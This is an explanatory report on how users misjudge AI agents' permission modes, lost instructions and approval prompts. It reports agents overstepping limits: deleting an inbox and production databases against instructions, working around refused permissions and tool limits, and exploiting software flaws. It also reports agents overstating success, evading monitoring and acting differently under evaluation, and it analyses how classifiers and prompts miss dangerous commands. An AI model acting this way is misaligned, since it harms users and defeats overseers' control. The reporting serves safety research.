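On 14 August 2026 Anthropic changed the starting mode for new sessions from Manual to auto for users on its Pro, Max and Team plans who had not chosen a default. In the formal account, this changes the machine's initial state, so a user can be wrong about the mode before the first event. Claude Code shows a notice the first time a session starts in auto under the new default. But the first session after an upgrade can still start in Manual if the program has not received its settings from Anthropic in time. A user may then see the usual prompts, conclude that nothing has changed, and encounter the new behaviour a session later. According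 to a later version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto has since become the built-in starting mode for all interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

The mode label is sometimes misleading. If a user starts a Claude Code session with bypass available and then chooses plan mode, Claude Code still instructs the model not to edit anything but no longer enforces this, so an edit the model attempts goes through without a prompt. The status bar shows "plan mode on" whether or not the restriction is enforced. When a user follows a session running on their own computer through Claude's website or mobile app, the menu there never shows bypass, so if someone switches to bypass at the computer, the menu keeps showing the earlier mode.

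| Machine state | User's belief | Resulting surprise | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auto, after two blocks in a row | Auto mode never stops to ask | The next block pauses the work | Blocking |
| Auto, resumed after an approval | I approved one command and am back in Manual | Later commands run without a prompt | Error |
| Auto, with a broad rule suspended | My rule still applies | The classifier blocks a command the rule allows | Error |
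| Auto, from the first moment of a session | Sessions start in Manual | The agent edits files without asking | Error |
| Plan, with bypass available | Claude Code prevents edits | An edit goes through | Error |
| Auto | Typing "switch to Manual" changes the mode | The mode stays the same | Augmenting |

The design makes these surprises possible, but the analysis doesn't show how often they happen. An unexpected pause wastes time, but users who rely on prompts to catch mistakes can lose files if the prompts unexpectedly stop appearing. The August change may well have made users safer on average, since the classifier caught more dangerous commands than people did in Anthropic's tests, but it left some users mistaken about who was checking.

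Claude Code handles other transitions better, telling users about the change when it matters. When a user approves a plan, the button names the mode the session will enter next, as in "Yes, and use auto mode". If an administrator turns auto mode off during a session, Claude Code displays a message about it.

### An instruction that disappeared

Users also limit agents by typing instructions. Ana, for example, might tell her agent not to pay until she has checked the tickets. In Claude Code, the classifier treats a message such as "don't push until I review" as a reason to block matching actions. ("Pushing" sends code changes to a shared copy of the project.) The classifier rereads the conversation each time instead of storing the message as a rule, so the limit can be lost if the message is no longer in the conversation.

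Messages vanish because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. When a long session approaches the limit, the harness replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. Anything the summary omits no longer influences the model unless it reaches the context some other way.

On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described what this may have done to her email. She had connected her inbox to OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a Mac mini at her home. She asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting emails. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced her posts and described her screenshot, in which she asked the agent at 6:00 pm what was going on. Over the next three minutes she told it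 not to do that, then to stop, then, in capital letters, to stop, while it kept running commands to delete old mail. She had to run to the computer to end it.

She explained that the same procedure had worked well on a "toy inbox", but her real inbox was so big that it triggered compaction, and "it lost my original instruction". Goldman (2026) reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that she had tried the agent on the test inbox for weeks and that she called the episode a "rookie mistake".

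If Yue was right, what happened closely resembles the cruise control case. The agent makes suggestions and waits while the instruction is in the model's context, but it may act on them when the instruction is missing. Compaction can remove the instruction without any command from the user. Yue still believed the agent would wait, and the chat gave her no reason to think otherwise. A chat app keeps old messages on the screen, so she could have scrolled up and read an instruction that the model no longer received.

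Yue said she had become overconfident because the procedure had worked for so long. If the toy inbox never filled the context during those weeks, every trial took place with r = 1, and she could not have learned from any number of them what the agent would do with r = 0. Similarly, Degani could have driven at 60 mph all night without learning what his car would do at 40.

Her messages telling the agent to stop also reveal an augmenting state. She expected them to stop the agent, but for at least three minutes she had no way to stop it from her phone.

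Compaction is a probable but unproven explanation for the deletions. A user suggested to Yue that standing instructions to "be proactive" might have caused them. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she replied that she had deleted all the such instructions she could find before the incident, but might have missed something and had not figured that part out. If a remaining instruction did contribute, the agent's behavior also depended on a line in a file that she had forgotten.

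The agent's own account seems to contradict hers. According to SmarterArticles' blog post *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), Yue later asked the agent if it remembered her instruction, and it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". This reply is weak evidence because her question mentioned the instruction, so the model had it in context when it answered, and a language model can readily apologize for something it has just read about. Still, the instruction may have been in context all along and the agent may have ignored it.

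Reports also disagree about the damage. Goldman wrote that the agent deleted her entire inbox, and Windows Central reported that it deleted hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* mentions only an attempt to delete emails.

### Does a lost instruction change behaviour?

Better evidence comes from an experiment that deliberately removed instructions. In *Governance Decay*, Shiyang Chen (2026) tested seven language models on nine office tasks. Each session opened with a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company. After a long stretch of harmless work, the agent received a request that would break the rule if carried out. A program checked whether the agent's final action broke it.

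While the full conversation was in context, the agents never broke the rule in 189 sessions. After one round of compaction, they broke it in 30% of sessions, and the two worst models broke it in 59%. Chen also checked whether the summary still contained the rule in 81 compacted sessions. It did in 18 of them, and the agents broke the rule in none of those. In the other 63, they broke it 40% of the time.

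Models might break rules more often in long sessions for other reasons, so Chen edited the summaries of one model, GLM-5.1, by hand. The model broke the rule in 60% of sessions when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen put it back. It also did not break the rule in a long conversation without compaction. This is strong evidence that the presence of the instruction is a state variable in Degani's sense, because changing it alone changes the response to the same request.

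The effect of compaction depends on things that a user is even less likely to know about. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user's standing instruction, but had no effect when Chen put the rule in the system message, a block of instructions that many harnesses protect from compaction. The effect also depended on which model wrote the summary. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of sessions when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from a DeepSeek model's. Shortening the summary from 300 words to 15 cut the share of rules that survived from 88% to 23%.

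The experiment used deliberately severe compaction, so the rates in everyday products may be much lower. Violations rose by 50 points for arbitrary company rules but by only 6 for rules such as not deleting a live database, which models often follow without being told. Users therefore risk losing instructions specific to them, such as "Don't touch my inbox until I say so", which nobody could guess from general good behaviour.

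### How far the comparison with autopilots goes

An autopilot has a fixed set of modes that its manufacturer can list. In a given mode and flight condition, it responds to the same input in the same way. Language-model agents differ in several ways, some of which affect the method more than others.

The most basic difference between an agent and Degani's car is that the agent's choice of action is partly random. The car seemed unpredictable because the driver could not see its state, whereas an agent can be unpredictable even to someone who knows its full state. In Chen's sessions without any rule, the agents took the forbidden action 47% of the time, so losing the instruction did not switch them from one fixed behaviour to another, as the speed of 40 mph did in the car.

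The method can handle this by replacing the machine's next state with a probability for each possible action. Two states then need separate treatment if an action the user cares about is noticeably more likely in one than in the other. An error state becomes a matter of degree, which Sheridan's measure of calibration can express. Suppose a user thinks there is a 1% chance that the agent will break a rule. While the rule is in context and the true probability is about zero, the user's miscalibration is about 0.01 bits. If compaction removes the rule and the true probability rises to 40%, the same belief is off by 1.7 bits.

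The number of states is a harder problem, because an agent's behaviour depends on its whole context, and no one can list every possible conversation, web page and file. Sorting the agent's activity into broad kinds can reduce the number. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) labelled each step in records of agents' work with an activity such as "search", "edit" or "execute", and built state machines from the sequences of labels. The machines for twelve sets of records had only 7 to 43 states.

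The number is that small largely because Cho and colleagues merge all moments that share the same latest activity, so the machine always has one state per activity plus a starting state. There is still encouraging evidence that the machines describe agents well. They could follow nearly every step in records not used to build them, but rejected at least 99.9% of real sequences after the researchers shuffled the steps. Knowing the previous activity removed 51 to 68% of the uncertainty about the next one.

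On tau2-bench, a set of customer-service tests, one machine built from the records of four language models could replay every model's runs perfectly. Cho and colleagues infer that the harness shapes the structure of an agent's behaviour more than the model does. If they are right, users could carry some of their expectations from one model to the next. But a perfect replay only shows that the shared machine allows every step, so two models could still follow the same paths with very different frequencies, which would matter to users.

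The labels also leave out which emails the agent deletes and whether the user has agreed, the details that matter most in a case like Yue's. A machine of this kind might show only that "delete" can follow "search".

Even parts of an agent that look mechanical can depend on how a model interprets language. Claude Code's classifier, for example, applies rules written in prose. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, a request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but a request to "force-push this branch" does. A pilot can look up the altitude at which an autopilot switches to level flight, but a user can only estimate how explicit a request must be, because that depends on how the model reads it.

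An agent's modes can also change from one version to the next. Before version 2.1.203 of Claude Code, auto mode blocked any direct push to a project's main branch. From that version it allowed routine pushes there, and from version 2.1.211 it allowed pushes to nearly any branch of the project, subject to checks on their content. The status bar showed "auto mode on" throughout. Aircraft software also changes between versions, as users of the 737-300 discovered, but these changes to one agent came within one summer's releases, and a new language model can change much more than a rule about pushing.

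### What remains of the method

Andre and Degani list three things a person needs to anticipate a machine: a complete and accurate model of its states, awareness of the events that change them, and a way to track the current one. A user of Claude Code could in principle have all three for the permission modes, the counters and the allow-rules, because these belong to the harness, which is ordinary software with a limited number of states. The method works here almost as it does for a cruise control. Before a release, a developer could check the harness against a plausible user's model of it and find many of the surprises in the table above.

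Nobody can have a complete model of how the language model will respond to every context, so the method can no longer guarantee that a design has no error states. Blocking states are also no longer sharply defined, because almost any action that the harness permits has some chance of happening. Engineers can still search for pairs of states that look the same to the user but lead to different behaviour. Chen found one such pair in an experiment by changing a single variable and counting the results, and an engineer would have to do the same for each new suspected pair.

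"Mode" is still the right unit for permissions, because a user who knows that a session is in Manual can predict fairly well which actions will wait for approval. But mode is too coarse for predicting what the agent will try to do with those permissions. Two sessions in auto mode can behave very differently if only one still has the instruction to wait in its context, or if they run different models. Having that instruction in context is also a mode in the broad sense of a state that determines how a system responds to the same input, but products don't name it or show it in a status bar. It makes more sense to call it a hidden state variable, and to describe an agent's state as its permission mode together with the rules in force, the instructions in context, its stored memory and the model version.

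Some of these variables can move from the second group to the first. If a user types "don't push until I review", the restriction lasts only as long as that text stays in the conversation. If the same user adds a deny rule for the push command, Claude Code blocks the command before the classifier runs, regardless of what the conversation contains, and the rule still applies after compaction. The rule covers only commands that match its pattern, but the user can see it in the settings.

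## What do users wrongly expect of their agents?

Users have expectations of an agent before they know anything about its modes. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people, most of them frequent chatbot users, use an agent for the first time. In hour-long video calls, each participant thought aloud while attempting two tasks with Manus, a general-purpose agent, or Operator, an OpenAI agent that is now part of ChatGPT Agent.

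The three possible tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. The interviewer asked participants from time to time what they thought was happening and what they expected next. This is close to a test of foresight, but Shome and colleagues report what participants said, not how often they were right.

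The researchers had chosen easy tasks, and most participants completed them and liked the agents. They still ran into five barriers:

- The agents' behaviour did not match users' mental models.
- The agents presumed trust, for example by asking for account logins early on.
- They did not adapt to how involved each person wanted to be.
- They produced more output than many users could follow.
- They were bad at recognising their own errors and limits.

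Operator asked people to press a "Take Over" button so that they could sign in to Google Slides and then hand back control. One participant thought they were being asked to make the slides themselves, and complained that the agent was "throwing the job back at me". Others typed only the first step of a task, planning to give the next one later, but the agent treated that step as the whole job.

Some participants expected too little of their agents. One thought they would have to supply source material for the slides and was delighted when the agent did the research itself.

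### Unstated preferences

A participant planning a holiday complained that the agent never asked whether they wanted one bed or two, or a view of the pool or the plaza. Another asked for slides about bats, got a series of photographs with hardly any text, and said, "It thinks I'm an expert at bats." A third participant described the problem as "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it".

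These people seem to have expected the agent to know their preferences or else ask about them, as a travel agent would. If Ana's four-year-old daughter gets in free, a person at the ticket desk would probably ask the girl's age, but Ana may never think to type it for an agent.

Other participants worried about this and wrote very long first prompts. Shome and colleagues call the general uncertainty "prompt gambling". So users often know that the agent lacks information about them, but they don't know which information it will need.

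The agent may also guess wrongly what the user wants done, which can cost the user money. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collected 695 incidents from two public databases. In one, a journalist asked Operator to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. It bought a dozen on the delivery service Instacart and charged about $31 to his card.

### What the agent does when something blocks it

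People also expect an agent to stop and tell them when it can't proceed. In the Johnny study, 14 of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked the agent as a bot. Operator generally froze without an error message. Many users did not realise anything had gone wrong, and some blamed their own computer's security settings.

When a user blocks one approach, a more capable agent is more likely to find another. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners, held between June and August 2026. One was debugging with OpenAI's Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission, and refused several of its requests. Eventually the agent stopped asking but kept working. The practitioner concluded that it had worked around the refusals, and could not tell whether its new approach respected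 them.

An agent that tries another way after a user refuses a command may have done nothing wrong. The user may have meant "not that way" or "not at all", and a refusal button does not distinguish between them. In an example from Salerno and colleagues, a user refuses an agent access to a passwords file. The agent is still free to look for the password elsewhere, but the user may have meant that it should not do anything that needs the password.

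Some workarounds are harder to excuse. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the company's cases into four groups, two of which are workarounds. In one, Claude got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. In the other, it used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web-fetching tool. In the remaining two groups, it exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted sensitive forms on real websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

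In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents ask the user anything, whether or not they should, in a test where a simulated user was always available. The agents consulted this user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. The rate was 45.6% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 8.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so someone who switches from Claude to Gemini should expect far fewer questions.

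### What permission covers

Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who gave an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent changed other projects too. Another practitioner found that an agent with full permission sometimes created extra files and edited the README, the file that introduces a project to its readers. Both agents had permission to make these changes, but their users had not expected them.

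A permission defines where an agent may act or which tools it may use, while the user's request defines the purpose. Human colleagues usually use a permission only for what was requested. Someone who borrows your keys to fetch a coat, for example, doesn't use them to do other things in your home. The interviewees seem to have expected the same of their agents.

Salerno and colleagues also surveyed 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 81.3% were more willing to grant access if it had clear bounds, and 82.2% if the agent ran in an isolated environment. Both restrictions are sensible ways to limit damage, but they don't help anyone predict what the agent will do within them.

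The survey doesn't measure how common such surprises are. After a trial, the researchers dropped a question about unexpected behaviour because the fixed answers felt too restrictive. The evidence that people misread permissions in this way therefore comes from a few interviews.

Of the 115 practitioners surveyed, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents do, whereas almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. Yet 62.6% of survey respondents doubted that agents were really doing what they claimed to be doing, so at least 41 people must have given both answers. Perhaps they meant that they understood the changes they reviewed. The interviewees were often sure about an agent's visible output and much less sure how it decided what to do.

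A person can also misjudge what a permission allows. In another incident that Wang and colleagues collected, a coding agent in the editor Cursor deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. The agent used an access token that the company had obtained for managing web domains, but that also allowed deletion.

### How often agents overreach

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues measures overreach in the most detail. They began with 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, and turned these into 286 tasks across ten areas, including travel, finance and software. Each task has a contract that contains the user's instruction, a list of criteria for finishing the task, and a list of actions the user did not authorise. A run counts as overreach if the agent takes any of these unauthorised actions, whether or not it finishes the task or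 causes harm.

For example, a user asks an agent to diagnose a code error and consult a forum. The agent finds the fix, but also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. It has met the criterion in C and taken an action in O. The environment never blocks such actions, because the test is whether the agent refrains from something it is able to do.

Zhang and colleagues ran each of 286 tasks with four models (Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash), at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents overreached in 19.2% of them. Rates for individual combinations ranged from 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6%, for GLM 5.3.

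Overall, the agents overreached about as often at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%). The stakes didn't matter much either. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, the agents overreached in 17.9% of runs when the forbidden action would directly harm safety or privacy and in 20.8% when it would not, a difference that was not statistically significant. They overreached more under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%), so a user who worries only about hackers would miss much of the problem.

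Agents that asked the simulated user before finishing overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. Asking may not account for all of it, since agents may ask more often on tasks where the limit is easier to see. The simulated user also refused every unauthorised proposal, whereas real users do not refuse them all.

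Zhang and colleagues write that someone who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one. That goes beyond their data, because they built the tasks from past cases of overreach and put pressure on the agent in each one. If only one everyday task in ten contained such a situation, and agents behaved well in the others, the everyday rate would be about 2%. But the benchmark counts only the actions listed in O, and its tasks are short, so it could miss other kinds of overreach.

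*SNARE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found nearly the same rate, with 19.51% of harmless requests leading to unauthorised extra actions. In one scenario, a user asked only for an old database to be moved to a new format, and all four agents shown leaked production credentials. But these scenarios were also designed to elicit overreach, so the similar results are weak evidence of how often agents overreach in ordinary use.

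Some evidence suggests that agents behave better in ordinary use than in safety evaluations. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar real situations, where an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six did worse in the evaluations. A model's guess about a test's purpose seemed to matter, since telling it the correct purpose and telling it an incorrect one moved its score substantially in opposite directions.

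Rates measured in real use are lower, but they cover other behaviours. Selena Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of overstating success in about 2% of them and of evading monitoring in about another 2%. Some agents merged code into a project's main branch without authorisation. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, reports that the company's monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in under 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single output from the model, and a long session can contain hundreds, so the share of affected sessions could be much higher.

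No one has published a good estimate of how often agents overreach in everyday tasks. The rate is probably well below one in five, but someone who delegates several tasks a day could still encounter overreach regularly.

### Why the expectations persist

One explanation is that people expect agents to behave like humans because agents use human-like language. The Johnny study offers some support. One participant came to treat the agent "as if it were an administrative assistant", and the complaint about throwing the job back is one you would make about a lazy colleague. The participants who waited for the agent to ask about hotel beds or slides also expected it to act as a considerate person would.

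But this is weak evidence for a causal claim. Shome and colleagues did not compare a chatty agent with a terse one, and some of their participants began by treating the agent as a rigid tool that needed every step spelled out. An experiment could give people the same agent with two styles of message and ask them to predict its next action. The human-language explanation would gain support if people more often predicted that the chatty version would stop or ask.

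Human-like language can also mislead people after a surprise. The agent that deleted the database in nine seconds wrote afterward that it had violated every principle it was given. Like the reply from Yue's agent, this is weak evidence of what happened, and *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) argues that a model's apology is no evidence at all. Users who revise their mental model of an agent because it apologized may replace one wrong expectation with another.

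There is better evidence for a second explanation, that people generalise from successes that are weak evidence of how an agent will do on the next task. Shome and colleagues asked participants to rate the agents' usability out of 100. Operator scored 88.8 for holiday planning and 69.8 for slides, while Manus scored 78.0 and 90.6. The groups were small, but someone who had tried only one task could easily have picked the wrong agent for the other. Participants' ideas of what an agent could do also remained tied to the tasks they had tried.

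Success at a task is even weaker evidence that the agent will stay within its authority. Across the 24 combinations that Zhang and colleagues tested, the completion rate and the overreach rate were uncorrelated. GLM 5.3 finished about 95% of its tasks, but in one configuration it both finished the task and did something unauthorised 24.8% of the time. Users still rely on past success. In the practitioner survey, 31.8% said they oversee an agent less closely once it has performed reliably.

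Agents' behavior also changes with each model version. Anthropic recreated one of its cybersecurity incidents in a simulation and found that Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, the model involved in the original incident. The newer models still did so at rates the company found concerning. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra differed even more in OpenAI's tests.

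These changes can make an experienced user's expectations out of date, but they can't explain the mistakes in the Johnny study, whose participants had never used an agent before. The changes in these tests were also improvements, so a user with old expectations would have been too pessimistic. None of these studies directly tested the effect of an update by measuring people's predictions before and after it.

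Weak feedback probably matters too. In the benchmark, 36.6% of the overreach occurred in tasks where the unauthorised action did no direct harm to safety or privacy. An agent can change something the user never opens, so the user might never notice an extra file or an archived promotion, and never learn that the agent does such things. Learning can be slow even with ordinary chatbots, which usually show users their output. In *Configuration Work*, Alcaras and Ricci (2025) followed eight students for seven months and found that they adjusted their expectations only gradually, through repeated use.

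### Vague instructions and faulty models

Another view is that users' mental models matter less than this suggests, because an agent's unexpected behavior may come from vague instructions, which the user could have written better, or from a model malfunction that nobody could have foreseen.

The main evidence for blaming instructions is an experiment by Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*. They gave Claude Code pairs of requests that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the agent was authorised to do. Claude Code took unrequested actions at a rate of 17.1% without the statement and never took one with it. Removing the statement also raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points on each of the models they compared across products.

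Qu and colleagues infer that the agent was matching the wording of the declaration instead of working out the limits from the task. Whether or not they are right, the practical advice for users is to state the limits. But users must first anticipate which limits the agent might cross. The practitioner whose agent changed the other projects could have told it to leave them alone, if that had seemed necessary. Many instructions are vague because the person who wrote them had the wrong mental model of the agent.

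The harness may also make up for a vague instruction. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), agents tested on the same benchmark took substantially more unrequested actions in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI than in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. But when Zhang and colleagues tested OpenHands and two other harnesses on a benchmark where all agents could ask the simulated user questions, the three harnesses differed by less than two percentage points overall.

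Agents don't always follow clear instructions, either. Replit's coding agent deleted a company's production database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to touch anything. Users also can't predict some behaviour because the developer hides its cause. Breunig recounts that Anthropic used safeguards hidden from users to limit Claude Fable 5's effectiveness at some AI research tasks, then reversed the decision under criticism. A researcher who got poor results couldn't tell whether a safeguard or an ordinary mistake had caused them.

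Wang and colleagues sorted their 695 incidents into 12 failure modes, according to whether the interaction broke down during the task, after an error, or over a longer period. One incident can involve several modes. The most common mode was "boundary violation", in which the agent does more than the user understood they had delegated. It appeared in 261 incidents, and in 91 of those the agent was working largely on its own. These counts reflect what people reported to the databases, so they don't show how common each failure is in use.

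The taxonomy classifies failures by what happened, not by what the user believed, so the mode alone is not enough to determine whether the user could have foreseen the failure. The last column below is therefore a judgement based on the incident descriptions.

| Incident | One failure mode involved | Would a better mental model have helped? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator buys eggs when asked to find cheap ones | Boundary violation | Yes. A search can end in a purchase if the agent is able to pay |
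| Amazon's Kiro agent, using an engineer's access rights, skips a two-person check and takes a cloud service offline | Overextension of delegated authority | Yes. An agent may use any rights it inherits |
| Replit's agent deletes a database during a freeze | Insufficient control | Partly. The user could have doubted that a typed ban would hold |
| Cursor's agent deletes a database with a token meant for managing domains | No timely intervention | Partly. Someone also had to know what the token allowed |
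| Lovable's coding agent writes an access check that lets in the people it should block | Failure goes undetected | Hardly. Testing the code would find this, but predicting the agent's actions would not |

Wang and colleagues argue that the same model can fail differently on the same task depending on how much it does at a stretch without a person involved. The journalist needed to know that Operator might not stop before using his card.

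A user who considered it a real possibility that Replit's agent would delete that database had reason to keep a backup the agent couldn't reach. The user didn't need to predict when the deletion would happen, and the objection about faulty models is correct that nobody could have done so.

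## Why do people approve requests without reading them?

Even if Ana never expected her agent to pay for the museum tickets, a permission prompt gives her a chance to stop the payment. But this only works if she reads the prompt and understands what approving it will do. People often do neither, for several reasons.

### What an approval rate can show

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. It said most of the commands were probably safe, but thought the rate was high enough to suggest that many users click through by reflex. Users accept only 61% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

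The 97% figure alone doesn't show whether users read the prompts. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 requests and 30 of them should be refused. A careful user refuses those 30, while a careless user reads nothing and refuses 30 at random. Both approve 97% of requests, but the careless user stops only about one of the bad ones. If only one request in 1,000 were bad, a perfect reader would approve 99.9%, and a 97% approval rate would mean that users were refusing too many.

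Suppose a share d of requests deserve refusal, and the user refuses a fraction h of these and a fraction f of the harmless ones. The approval rate is then 1 − dh − (1 − d)f. When d is small, this rate depends almost entirely on f, but safety depends on h. Measuring h requires knowing which requests are bad, so *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organisations plant known-bad requests among the real ones and count how many their reviewers catch.

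The lower approval rate for plans is also hard to interpret, because users may reject a plan to have it improved, which is rarely why they reject a single command. Still, the figure shows that users don't accept everything an agent proposes.

Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts. Anthropic found that in June 2026 nearly half of command-line users had a rule allowing some or all shell commands, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also found that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

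Some people choose "Always Allow" without considering whether the commands are safe. Before an experiment on consent prompts, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 participants about their habits. Thirteen said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away, and only three said they read prompts carefully.

### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic measured h in a trial with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked on code in a test environment. In each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the trial was about permission prompts. If they approved the command, nothing dangerous ran.

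Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier that reviews actions in auto mode. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved, and allowed 6 that testers had refused.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

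The testers added very little to the classifier. If a refusal from either had been enough to stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the classifier alone.

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They would have refused about 17 if they had spotted these commands as often as they spotted the rest, so the commands that the classifier missed were probably also harder for people to recognise. A second reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first, but these testers missed most of the commands that the classifier missed.

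The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but fatigue within the session explains only a small share of the approvals. If the refusal rate had stayed at 17%, about 179 testers would have stopped the command instead of 143, and some 870 would still have approved it. Most testers therefore approved the command for reasons that were already present near the start of the session.

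The decline may also reflect differences between testers, since each saw only one planted command and the two rates come from different people. Anthropic did not report whether it randomized the command's position. If the position wasn't random, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the beginning.

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it published the trial to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It also did not report how often the testers or the classifier stopped harmless commands in the trial, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

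The testers also had none of their own files at stake and were being paid to complete a coding task. Older research on browser warnings suggests that this matters. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes a laboratory study in which more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through a warning, because they felt safe or wanted to finish the task. In another experiment, 57 people saw a warning while logging in to a bank's website. Overall, 47% turned back, but 64% of those using their own passwords did.

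People guarding their own files might therefore refuse more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. But they would have to refuse more than six times as many as the testers did to match the classifier, and the difference in the bank experiment was much smaller. Simon Willison, commenting on Anthropic's results, accepted that auto mode is better than constant prompts but noted that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

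### People who know they are looking for threats

People do much better when they expect danger. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game on his site, Scale X. Players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure, and about 34% of the commands are threats. The average player caught two-thirds of the threats.

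Unlike in Anthropic's trial, threats in the game were common, players knew they had to look for them, and an average game lasted only about ten decisions. Many players also came from Hacker News, a site popular with programmers. We can't tell from the comparison which difference mattered most, but it does show that many people can recognise a dangerous command when they look for one. Ignorance is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the testers' low score.

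Some players caught threats by blocking nearly everything, which would soon make an agent useless at work. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players blocked `rm -rf dist/`, which only deletes old build files, 45% of the time.

Even in such short games, players missed fewer threats after the first couple of commands and then more towards the end. Wauters points out that they may have been rushing as time ran out, so the later increase is weak evidence of fatigue.

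### Habituation

People respond less and less to something that keeps appearing, an effect psychologists call habituation. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of research on computer warnings, describes a study in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to about 2 within three exposures.

Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, looked for the same effect in the brain. They showed 22 people 20 security warnings and 20 pictures of ordinary software, six times each in random order, while a scanner measured their brain activity. Activity in regions that process images fell steadily over the six repetitions. Some regions responded more to warnings than to ordinary software, but their response to warnings faded about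 as quickly.

Reduced brain activity may only mean that familiar things take less effort to recognise, so it doesn't prove that someone will make a worse decision. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) also tested behaviour. In a three-week field experiment, people became substantially less likely to heed permission warnings, but the decline was much slower when the warnings' appearance varied.

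Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. Three experiments in *The Fog of Warnings* showed that people who get used to ordinary notifications also respond less to security warnings that look similar or require the same action. This can happen even if they can consciously tell the two apart. A programmer may therefore start using an agent with a habit of dismissing prompts, learned from other software, which could help explain why Anthropic's testers did badly from the start.

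### The browser warnings of 2013

In a 2009 laboratory study, 90% of participants who tried to reach their bank's website clicked through the warning in Firefox 2, but only 55% clicked through the redesigned warning in Firefox 3. By 2013 many security researchers nevertheless believed that people ignored warnings whatever the warnings said.

Akhawe and Felt tested the belief outside the laboratory with data from more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Google Chrome. Users heeded most warnings about malicious software and fake websites, which were rarely false alarms, and clicked through only 7 to 23% of them.

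The results were very different for SSL warnings, which appear when a browser can't verify that a website is what it claims to be. Users clicked through 33.0% of these in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. Akhawe and Felt considered five explanations for the difference:

- Firefox required three clicks to continue and Chrome only one. This probably mattered little, because Chrome's malware warnings took more clicks than Firefox's and users still clicked through them more often.
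- Firefox's warning looked more alarming, with a picture of a policeman. This probably contributed.
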